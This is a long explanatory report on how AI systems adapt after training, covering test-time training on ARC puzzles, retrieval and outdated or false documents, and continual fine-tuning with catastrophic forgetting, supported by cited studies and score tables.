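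Using the formula (*A* − *F*) / (*P* − *F*) with the average person as *P*, the training recovered 28.8 of the 41.9 points of mismatch for the team's own model, or 69%. The share falls to 36% if *P* is instead the 97.8% of puzzles that the study's participants solved when taken together. Both shares slightly overstate the effect of the training, because the adapted system also voted over several versions of each puzzle and the unadapted one did not.

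The public scores are probably too high in any case. The team had tuned its settings on 80 of the public puzzles, which were also on the internet when Llama's developers collected its training text. The combined system scored 47.5% on puzzles the organisers had kept hidden. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on a contest built around the benchmark, treats a gap of more than ten points between public and hidden puzzles as a sign of overfitting. The combined system's gap was about fifteen points.

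### How much of the gain is knowledge of the puzzles?

Test-time training adds no new observations, because the three demonstrations were already in the prompt. An ideal learner would have learned all it could from them there, so the gain must come either from the model having used its prompt poorly or from information that someone added while preparing the training data.

The transformations are information of the second kind. A person who understands the puzzles knows that a rule about shapes doesn't usually depend on whether the shape is red or blue, and uses that knowledge to build the practice set. Without the transformations, the system lost 16 of its 29 successes. Two thirds of its improvement over the unadapted model depended on them.

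Human knowledge also went into the preliminary fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues used a hand-written library that generates endless variations of the 400 public training puzzles, along with 6,426 puzzle generators written by GPT-4 models. After test-time training, a model fine-tuned without the GPT-4 generators did better than the one fine-tuned with them.

Tasks without symmetries give some idea of how well the method works by itself. Akyürek and colleagues also tested a Llama model with eight billion weights on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied language and reasoning tasks, with ten worked examples for each. These tasks can't be rotated or recoloured, so the only way to create more examples was to hide each one in turn and shuffle the rest.

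| Method on BIG-Bench Hard | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Training on single pairs | 51.5% |
| Test-time training on one fixed ordering | 55.7% |
| Full test-time training | 57.8% |

The gain over the prompt was 7.3 points, much smaller than on ARC. Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least two. The largest gains came on matching brackets and on a task about humorous changes to names, while the score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The team suspects that training helps most when examples share a pattern and least when the answer needs a calculation in several steps, but leaves the question open.

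This comparison is limited because the model had to answer without intermediate reasoning in both conditions. A model that can write out its steps may get much of the benefit of the training from the same prompt, since writing out steps should help with logical expressions.

To use the method outside puzzles, someone has to know which transformations are safe. For example, the assistant that has to learn a shipping company's private scripting language might turn five sample scripts into 250 by transforming them. Renaming the variables throughout a script leaves its meaning unchanged, but reversing the order of its lines usually doesn't.

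### From the 2024 contest to tiny networks

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, offered a prize in 2024 for the first system to solve 85% of its private puzzles. Nobody won it, but the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved that score but kept its code closed, so the first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training. Chollet and colleagues note that no system that predicted the output grid directly with fixed weights scored above 11%.

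*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) describes the ARChitects' method and reports how much each part contributed on the 400 public puzzles. Their model also had eight billion weights and happened to start from the same 18.3%.

| Step added | Score |
|---|---|
| Preliminary fine-tuning only | 18.3% |
| Test-time training | 44.5% |
| Answers from 16 transformed versions of the puzzle | 62.5% |
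| Choosing the answer that scores well in every version | 67.6% |
| A more thorough search for candidate answers | 71.6% |

Test-time training gave the largest single gain, but the other steps together added slightly more than it did. The selection step multiplies the probabilities that the model gives an answer across 16 transformed versions of the puzzle. The model writes a grid cell by cell and can't go back, so a mistake in the first row may look convincing in one orientation. In another, it comes near the end, where the model has more of the grid to judge it against. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 in one orientation and 0.01 in three others, while the right one has 0.3 in all four. The products are 0.0000006 and 0.0081, so the system picks the right answer. Here too the system relies on a person's knowledge that the orientations are equivalent.

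For each puzzle, training took 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and the whole procedure cost about two cents. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate text before answering, scored 82.8% on the same public set without retraining, at about $17 a puzzle.

A system with fixed weights could also match the contest winners, given enough computing for search. On a separate leaderboard that allowed about a thousand times more computing, Jeremy Berman's system, which searched for solutions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. This was level with the ARChitects, although on different hidden puzzles. So in 2024, training on the puzzle could reach this score with much less computing than search.

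ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-time training won again, but with much lower scores. The first-placed team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, added a lot of synthetic data and reached 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. The contest limited entrants to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

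The same report describes a group of very small networks that do nearly all of their learning at test time. The most extreme is CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes, only on the puzzle it is solving. The training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that the simplest rule behind the demonstrations is probably the intended one. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has seven million weights and improves a draft answer over up to 16 rounds. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

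In its original set-up, TRM trains on the public training puzzles and the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together, so a lesson from one can help with another. These results therefore don't show how well it learns from one puzzle alone. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, October 2026), a controlled study, removed this advantage by training TRM and VARC on one test puzzle at a time, with or without earlier training on the public puzzles. VARC is a network of 18 million weights that treats the grids as images.

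That earlier training raised TRM's best score from 19.6% to 37.5%, and VARC's score from 35.5% to 40.0%. How much it adds therefore depends heavily on the network. Without it, a suitable network can still learn to solve over a third of the puzzles from only a few demonstrations of each and transformed copies of those demonstrations.

The study also varied the length of the test-time run. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, the short run trained the network on about 15,000 pairs and the long run on about 300,000. The long run did better in every comparison, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. It also took more than ten times as much processor time. For VARC, this was about half an hour per puzzle, compared with two or three minutes for the short run.

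Using more transformations didn't reliably improve results. Going from 51 versions of each puzzle to 1,001 improved TRM in nine of ten comparisons but VARC in only three. This doesn't contradict the 55% loss that Akyürek and colleagues found when they removed transformations, because both settings here kept some. Each configuration was run only once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

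An ARC score means little unless we know how much training produced it. Some of the apparent progress between published systems could come from differences in how long each one trained on the test.

### Reasoning models that don't retrain

The leading models now solve nearly all the puzzles in Chollet and colleagues' benchmark with fixed weights, by reasoning at length about the demonstrations in the prompt. In their report on the 2024 contest, they had instead expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on unfamiliar tasks, and to become popular in commercial systems from 2026.

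At first this was expensive and needed a harness. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at 81 cents a puzzle, and a harness from the company Poetiq, which made it revise its answers repeatedly, raised this to 54% at $31. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that collects up to 29 candidate answers from several frontier models, which work from text, images or code. A judging model then reads all the reasoning side by side. This solver reached 72.9% at $39 a puzzle. Comparing the reasoning solved seven more test items than majority voting would have, because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong.

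By the middle of 2026 the harness was no longer necessary. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In the newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto puts GPT-5.6 above 90% on both benchmarks at a negligible cost per puzzle, so the price advantage of test-time training has also shrunk.

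Small networks have improved too, mostly on the older benchmark. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-weight network trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on one processor. The company measured the score itself.

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Tiny network, trained on one puzzle | 20% | 4% |
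| TRM | Tiny network, trained on all the puzzles' demonstrations | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant | Small network, trained on ARC data | about 76% | about 17% |
| NVARC | Language model with test-time training | not given | 24% |
| Land | Frontier models with search and a judge, fixed weights | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Frontier model reasoning in context, fixed weights | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The scores come from a mixture of public and hidden puzzles, so only large differences are meaningful. For example, the three small networks lose more than three quarters of their score on the harder benchmark, while Opus 5 loses seven points.

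Anyone with access to a model that reasons well enough in context does not need test-time training for these puzzles. How far this generalizes depends on how new the puzzles still are. Chollet designed the benchmark so that nobody could prepare for a particular puzzle, but developers can prepare for this type of puzzle because the format of ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019. Chollet and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that the reasoning of frontier models still depends on how well their training covered the subject, and that this has produced new forms of benchmark contamination. If they are right, part of the improvement came from selection, because the developers' training now covers what used to be outside it.

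Even the older claim of novelty is open to dispute. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about another small network trained at test time, says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. On that view, ARC-AGI-1 mostly tests new combinations of known ideas and contains few rules that are absent from training. This would help to explain why small networks do so well on it. (ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, replaces the puzzles with interactive games.)

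A clean test would take a task that a frontier model fails and compare the model with and without a short training run on it. Outside researchers can't run this test on the leading models because they don't have the weights. The ARC results support the narrower claim that training on the task beats describing it when the model is too small, or was trained on too little of that kind of task, to use the description, when there are worked examples with reliable answers, and when someone can safely generate more examples from them. Cost used to be another reason to train, and may still be one for an organisation that runs a small model on its own machines.

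### Training on a single open problem

Some problems have no worked examples because nobody has solved them, but a program can still score each attempt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes a method, TTT-Discover, that uses these scores as the training signal. A language model proposes solutions to one problem, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of solution more likely. The cycle then repeats.

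The usual alternative keeps the weights fixed. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, asks a language model for improvements, stores the best ones and puts them into later prompts. But a prompt holds only a few past attempts, whereas training can adjust the weights using every scored attempt. SOAR, one of the prize-winning papers at the 2025 ARC contest, combines the two approaches by searching for programs that solve the puzzles and then fine-tuning the model on the record of that search. Chollet and colleagues credit this method with improvements of up to 52% for open models on ARC-AGI-1.

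Training for discovery should also aim for the best single result rather than a high average. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score because a released model has to serve many users on many tasks. In discovery, a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time if another attempt beats everything known, so TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best attempts. Using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the team reports new best results on several problems in mathematics, on code for graphics processors and on removing noise from measurements of single cells, at a few hundred dollars a problem.

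TTT-Discover is stronger evidence for training than the puzzles are, because its reported results beat the best known solutions, including some found by search with closed frontier models. But it covers only a narrow kind of problem, where the score is fast to compute, hard to cheat and rises gradually. Hinton and Nowlan's landscape, where one arrangement in a million scores and the rest get nothing, would give the training no direction until the model hit the answer by chance. Most tasks supply neither a score like this nor worked examples, so a system training on them has to find its own signal. An agent that does a long series of different jobs also needs to retain what it learns, whereas TTT-Discover trains the weights for one problem and is not designed to generalise to the next.

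## Does looking things up keep a system current?

A written record stays useful for as long as it is true, unlike an adapter trained on one puzzle, which doesn't help with the next. Retrieval relies on such records, which may be a company's manuals or the whole web. Engineers often call combining search with a language model retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it usually has five steps.

1. *Indexing.* Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Many search engines also index the words themselves.
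2. *Query.* The model or the harness turns the user's question into a search query.
3. *Ranking.* The search software scores passages by how well they match the query, and sometimes by other signals such as date, and returns the best few.
4. *Insertion.* The harness copies the results into the context beside the question. Web search tools often insert only a title and a short extract, called a snippet, and the model has to open the page to get the rest.
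5. *Answer.* The model writes its answer with the passages in its context.

Many assistants can repeat the middle three steps until they have enough evidence or run out of budget. The process can fail at any point. The model may search for last year's tax rate, an old page may outrank the new one, or the model may misread a table on the right page.

### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data end. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives September 2024 as the reported cutoff of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so its training data ended almost a year before release. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable, since *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that give too early a date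 while inventing events from long after their training.

Nothing in an answer shows that it is out of date. A model's weights don't record when a fact stops being true, and the model names a former chief executive as fluently as a current one. An answer may also rely on an outdated fact without stating it, as when a model recommends a treatment based on guidance that doctors have since dropped.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested 12 models on medical advice that experts had reversed. On reversals from long before training, the models scored between 88% and 100%. On recent ones they scored between 61% and 90%, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of the drop.

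### Questions whose answers have changed

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025, updated with tests from August 2026) asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, such as who currently runs a given company. The models could search the web up to twice per question. They searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and whenever a model didn't search, it was wrong. Overall accuracy ranged from 60.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71.4% for GPT-5.

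Kale then stopped letting the models decide when to search. A simple script sent every question to Google, had the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and put the summary in the prompt. Accuracy rose to between 85.3% and 90.9%. Searching every time explains only part of the gain. GPT-5 had skipped the search on about 8% of the questions, and answering those as accurately as the rest would have added about 6 of the 19.5 points it gained. The other points probably came from better queries or better pages.

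*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since February 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of the open-ended questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it. If a model trained on the new facts would get everything right, search recovered about nine tenths of the accuracy Luna lost because the facts had changed. Some correct answers without search are to be expected, because a well-informed model can guess. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), models with no internet access correctly answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of questions about fresh news.

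Results are worse on harder questions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B with different search tools on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, taken from three earlier collections. Many of the questions require several steps of reasoning.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
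|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 did worse with three of the four tools than it did from memory. Its memory was unusually good for this test, because 91 of the questions concern 2025 and its training data run to the end of that August. Weak search results seem to have replaced answers it already had. Qwen knew few of the answers from memory and gained from every tool. But the quality of the results can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen did about as well with Tavily as with OpenAI's search. GPT-5.4 may be better at using the tool its developer built for it.

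For three models, Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy when the prompt contained only the right pages, a reasonable stand-in for a system prepared for the new conditions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 35.4% from memory, 58.3% with search and 70.8% with the right pages, so search closed 65% of the gap between the other two scores. It closed 44% of the gap for Qwen and 26% for GLM-4.7-Flash, another open model.

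### Where the search goes wrong

Kale and Hu's team disagree about whether more failures come from finding evidence or from using it. Kale attributes most failures on changed facts to bad queries and poor sources, and only 7% to 16% to misuse of good evidence. Hu's team found that 89% of GPT-5.4's failures involved an error after retrieval, against 28% with an error before or during it. Part of the difference comes from counting, because Kale put each failure in one category while Hu's team let a failure count in both. Hu's team also reran the model with the missing pages supplied, which exposed reasoning errors that a failed search would otherwise have hidden. Kale's questions each need only one fact, so the model has less to get wrong once it has the right page.

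Walters and colleagues found a simpler problem. Models often don't open the pages their searches return. In August 2026 they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and said he was, citing PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own search tool.

Across seven model configurations given identical search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Readers can often catch the error by following the link, since the cited page contradicted 27 of the 33 out-of-date answers to questions that asked for a source.

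When a model uses search, its confidence is a poor warning that its answer may be wrong. Kale asked the models to rate their certainty on questions about settled facts. Without search, their ratings matched their accuracy fairly well. Search raised their accuracy but raised their confidence too much, and for GPT-5-mini the average gap between the two grew from 0.10 to 0.27.

### When the page contradicts the weights

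Retrieval can correct a model only if the model uses the retrieved text when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Early studies got very different results. One found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, and another that they accepted the new one about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to how the passages were made. The first study swapped a name in an existing text, which left details that still fitted the old answer, while the second used fluent text written to support the new one.

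Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, each with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last column comes from a run with only 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
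|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Models rarely gave an answer that matched neither source. In the middle condition they did so in 0.7% to 5.9% of cases, except for DeepSeek, which did so in 25.5% of cases and kept its own answer in only about a fifth. The instruction had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they all did so almost every time.

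After committing to an answer, Claude accepted the false sentence for 95.3% of obscure subjects but only 71.7% of well-known ones. The test used artificial sentences and stable facts, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a famous fact really changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context persuades models least on changing facts. This is discouraging, because those are the facts that most need looking up. It is also the opposite of what we would expect from the small networks trained by Ku and colleagues, which relied more on context when their environment had been unstable.

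Walters and colleagues looked inside three open models to see how an outdated answer survives. They gave each model a footballer's current Wikipedia page, along with a list of facts that still named his former club, and estimated which club the model favoured at each layer. When two of the models failed, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the final layer. In the third, the old club led throughout. Because the list in the prompt also supported the old club, the models' memory may not be the only reason it won.

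### Outdated and false pages

A model that accepts whatever it retrieves will also accept wrong information. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions. When a model was wrong and a user or document supplied the right answer, it switched to that answer 78% to 90% of the time on average. When the model was right and the user or document was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

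Outdated pages are especially hazardous because they were once correct and may come from an official source. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer had been reversed. When a model answered a question correctly by itself, they showed it a document with the old answer. In medicine, this overturned 30% of the correct answers from a small Llama model and 37% from a small Qwen model. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones. Up-to-date documents corrected 97% to 100% of the medical errors. *HoH* (2025) also found that retrieving only outdated passages was worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

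Giving a model the current date often isn't enough for it to recognize that advice is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old advice with two current dates, one before the advice lapsed and one after. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in only 6 of 50 cases. It switched in all 50 once the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying. Smaller models improved much less.

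The search software can also favour newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues scored each document *d* for a question *q* by

*s* = 0.5 × similarity(*d*, *q*) + 0.5 × recency(*d*) + 0.1 if *d* contains wording that marks a replacement.

A retrieval system can favor newer documents by ranking them on the average of their similarity to the query and their recency, which runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose the oldest document is a 2015 guideline with a similarity of 0.8, and the newest is its 2025 revision with a similarity of 0.7. Similarity alone would pick the 2015 version, but the averages are 0.40 and 0.85, so the system picks the revision. The share of right answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points with this method when the documents' dates were accurate, but the method never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

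Preferring the newest page also fails when that page answers a slightly different question or repeats old news. Hu and colleagues built fixed sets of documents to test this in models including GPT-5.4-mini.

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| The right pages only | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| Outdated and off-target pages added | 55.6% |
| Redated and invented pages added as well | 43.1% |
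| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

In the last row, the right pages were still in the prompt, but the model did no better than with no documents. Asking it to judge each document before answering raised the score in that row to 43.1%, and to 57.6% when the addresses were visible. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from having the model write out its own answer and the passage's answer separately before choosing. On passages with swapped names, this method reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a plain warning about conflicts.

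### Rules nobody has written down

In every test so far, somebody had already recorded the answer. Suppose the warehouse staff at the shipping company started rejecting parcels with folded labels last week, and nobody has added this rule to the manual. A search can at best return records of rejected parcels, and the model then has to infer the rule from them. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, models did worse at this than at applying a written rule. An agent can add its own entries to the store as it works, but it first has to discover something worth recording.

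A new rule also takes time to reach the store, and until then the old page is the best one available. Web search is unsuitable for facts that change by the minute, such as share prices, so a system needs a direct connection to the data. Hu and colleagues left such facts out of their test.

Finding a written procedure doesn't guarantee that a model can carry it out. Dou and colleagues put the complete document in the prompt, which in effect assumes a perfect search, and even the best model of the time failed more than three quarters of the tasks. *From Context to Skills* (2026) proposes that a model first practise on the document for five rounds of five tasks, with the resulting written skills added to later prompts. This moves the difficulty from finding the procedure to predicting where a model using it will go wrong.

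Retrieval is enough when a reliable source has recorded the change, the search returns the current version, and the model can already use the information. In the case of the library function with reversed inputs, the maintainers publish the new order and the version it applies from, and the assistant can already call the function. But the assistant learned the old order in training and has no obvious cue to check it, so the harness should look up the documentation for the installed version every time, as Kale's script did with Google. Retrieval is also enough for lists of office-holders, price lists and current drug labels, provided that somebody removes old versions from the index or marks when each one lapsed.

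## Can a model's weights be updated continually after release?

Much of what an experienced employee knows isn't written anywhere, so a system can't retrieve it. Continual fine-tuning could instead store what a model learns on the job in its weights. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI systems need this and how soon it will work.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that the tools didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and rewrote its bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. He compared this to a saxophone class in which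 each student makes one attempt and then leaves written notes for another beginner, who still won't be able to play, however good the notes are. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025 that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, since ten million Nobel-winning biologists who couldn't read a new textbook would still make many breakthroughs (The Singju Post, 2025). He also thought the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems", because models already learn within a context window and he saw no reason in principle why a window couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. But a larger window would help only if models could use what is in it, and in the tests by Dou and colleagues scores fell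 as the input grew longer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel on Patel's podcast in November 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic went further than Amodei and forecast that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. That had not clearly happened by autumn 2026, though the forecast is hard to judge because "satisfying" has no agreed test. In August, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still discussed continual learning as something to come. In October, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) said that no general solution had emerged for agents that learn by trial and error. Patel had predicted in December 2025 that companies would probably release something in 2026 that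 they called continual learning, but that human-level learning was another five to ten years away.

Some of the disagreement is about whether models learn in a fundamentally different way from people or just less well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's June post, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees these as differences of degree. He also thinks that other problems, such as getting confused during long software tasks, are what limit models on most useful work.

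The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik make a more fundamental criticism in a March 2026 paper, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* (2026). They argue that AI systems depend on engineers to choose the data, design the training and rebuild a model that fails in new conditions. They propose a system that learns both by observation and by trial and error, with a controller that decides when to use each. Simulated evolution over millions of lifetimes would shape the controller, much as natural selection shaped animals' ability to learn. This remains a proposal, and it would need realistic simulators that run faster than real time.

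### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a model's weights change to fit new material. It can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose such a model prices parcels for a shipping company, with a charge *a* for every parcel and a surcharge *b* for refrigerated ones. It has learned from ordinary parcels, which cost €10, so *a* = 10 and *b* = 0. The company then starts carrying refrigerated parcels at €30, and the new training data contain only those.

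The model predicts €10 for a refrigerated parcel, which is €20 too low. Both weights contribute equally to this price, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at *a* = 20 and *b* = 10. The refrigerated price is now right, but the model predicts €20 for an ordinary parcel instead of €10. Weights of *a* = 10 and *b* = 20 would have got both prices right. Training did not lead to that solution because every pair of weights that adds up to 30 fits the new data equally well.

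In general, a developer wants weights *θ* that keep the total loss

*L*₁(*θ*) + *L*₂(*θ*) + … + *L*_k(*θ*)

low over all *k* tasks so far. If the old data are gone, training can measure only the last term. A large network has billions of weights, and many of them serve several skills at once, so a change that helps with the new task can disturb skills that seem unrelated to it.

Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers kept fine-tuning language models on new instructions. Among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Some of the loss was recoverable because the models still had the knowledge but no longer applied it correctly to the task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during training prevented most of this recoverable loss. Meinert and colleagues describe a temporary form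 of forgetting, the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training moves to a new one and later recovers. A test in the middle of an update could therefore overstate the lasting damage.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also retain its old skills but become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in a 2024 paper in *Nature* by training networks on long sequences of tasks. The networks gradually got worse at learning each new task, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

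One cause is that neurons stop working. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If an update makes the sum negative for every input in the data, the neuron always outputs zero and the gradient for its weights is also zero, so training usually can't reactivate it. The remaining neurons may also come to respond in similar ways, and the weights may grow large, which makes them slower to adjust. A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and long training reduces this variety.

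Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least-used neurons to new random values. Richard Sutton, a coauthor, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. However, Dohare and colleagues' *Nature* paper mainly concerns the ability to keep learning, rather than the ability to retain old skills. Resetting seldom-used neurons might even erase a skill that the network seldom needs.

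Nobody knows how much this affects large language models, because developers have rarely updated the same model thousands of times in a row. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a study of models that learn from a stream of claims, lists as an open question whether many small updates eventually do more harm than good.

### Protecting what a model already knows

A developer can prevent a model from forgetting by never updating it, or by keeping a separate model for every task. Meinert and colleagues point out that the first approach gives up further learning, while the second needs more and more storage or computing as tasks are added. Practical methods try to avoid both problems.

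*Replay* mixes old data into the new. If the parcel model also trains on a few ordinary parcels, only *a* = 10 and *b* = 20 fit all the parcels. Hou and colleagues describe a method for language models that adds a small share of the original training text and raises the learning rate again at the start of the new training. Models with up to ten billion weights learned from new text this way and still did almost as well on the old text.

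New web text may itself provide some replay, because it keeps mentioning old facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on text from after the models' cutoffs also improved accuracy on questions about earlier events in five of six models. The paper attributes the more pessimistic results of older research largely to an assumption that each batch of data has nothing in common with the last. That assumption is more realistic for training on a company's private scripting language than for training on news.

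*Penalties on important weights* can work without the old data. After learning the old task, the developer estimates how much each weight mattered to it. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, then trains on

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_new(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*_i (*θ*_i − *θ**_i)²,

where *θ**_i is the old value of weight *i*, *F*_i is its estimated importance, and *λ* sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. In the parcel model, *F* is positive for *a* and zero for *b*, because no ordinary parcel used the surcharge. Training therefore leaves *a* at 10 and raises *b* to 20. A large network has few such unused weights, and every task adds more weights to protect.

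Both methods can also protect a fact that is no longer true. Suppose a fuel charge adds €2 to every parcel, and the first new invoices are all for refrigerated parcels, which now cost €32. The penalty would lead the model to raise the refrigeration surcharge to €22 and keep quoting €10 for ordinary parcels instead of €12. Replaying old invoices would have the same effect. Neither method identifies which knowledge is out of date, so the developer has to know.

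*Separate adapters* leave the main model unchanged. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 16.8 million of them. A LoRA adapter can represent a change to this grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 weights, under 1% of the original number. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But the harness has to select the right adapter for each request, and Transformer notes that the technique suits small updates better than large changes of skill. If the developer merges each adapter into the main weights to avoid managing hundreds of them, forgetting can return as the changes add up.

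*Sparse updates* change only a small part of the network. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes finding a reusable part of the network that serves a given function and training only that part. Some recent models look up particular short sequences of tokens in a large table. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with a method that trains only the table rows that the new task uses. Such methods limit the damage if the designer has found the right part to train. In the parcel model, that part is *b*, and training only *a* would have done severe damage.

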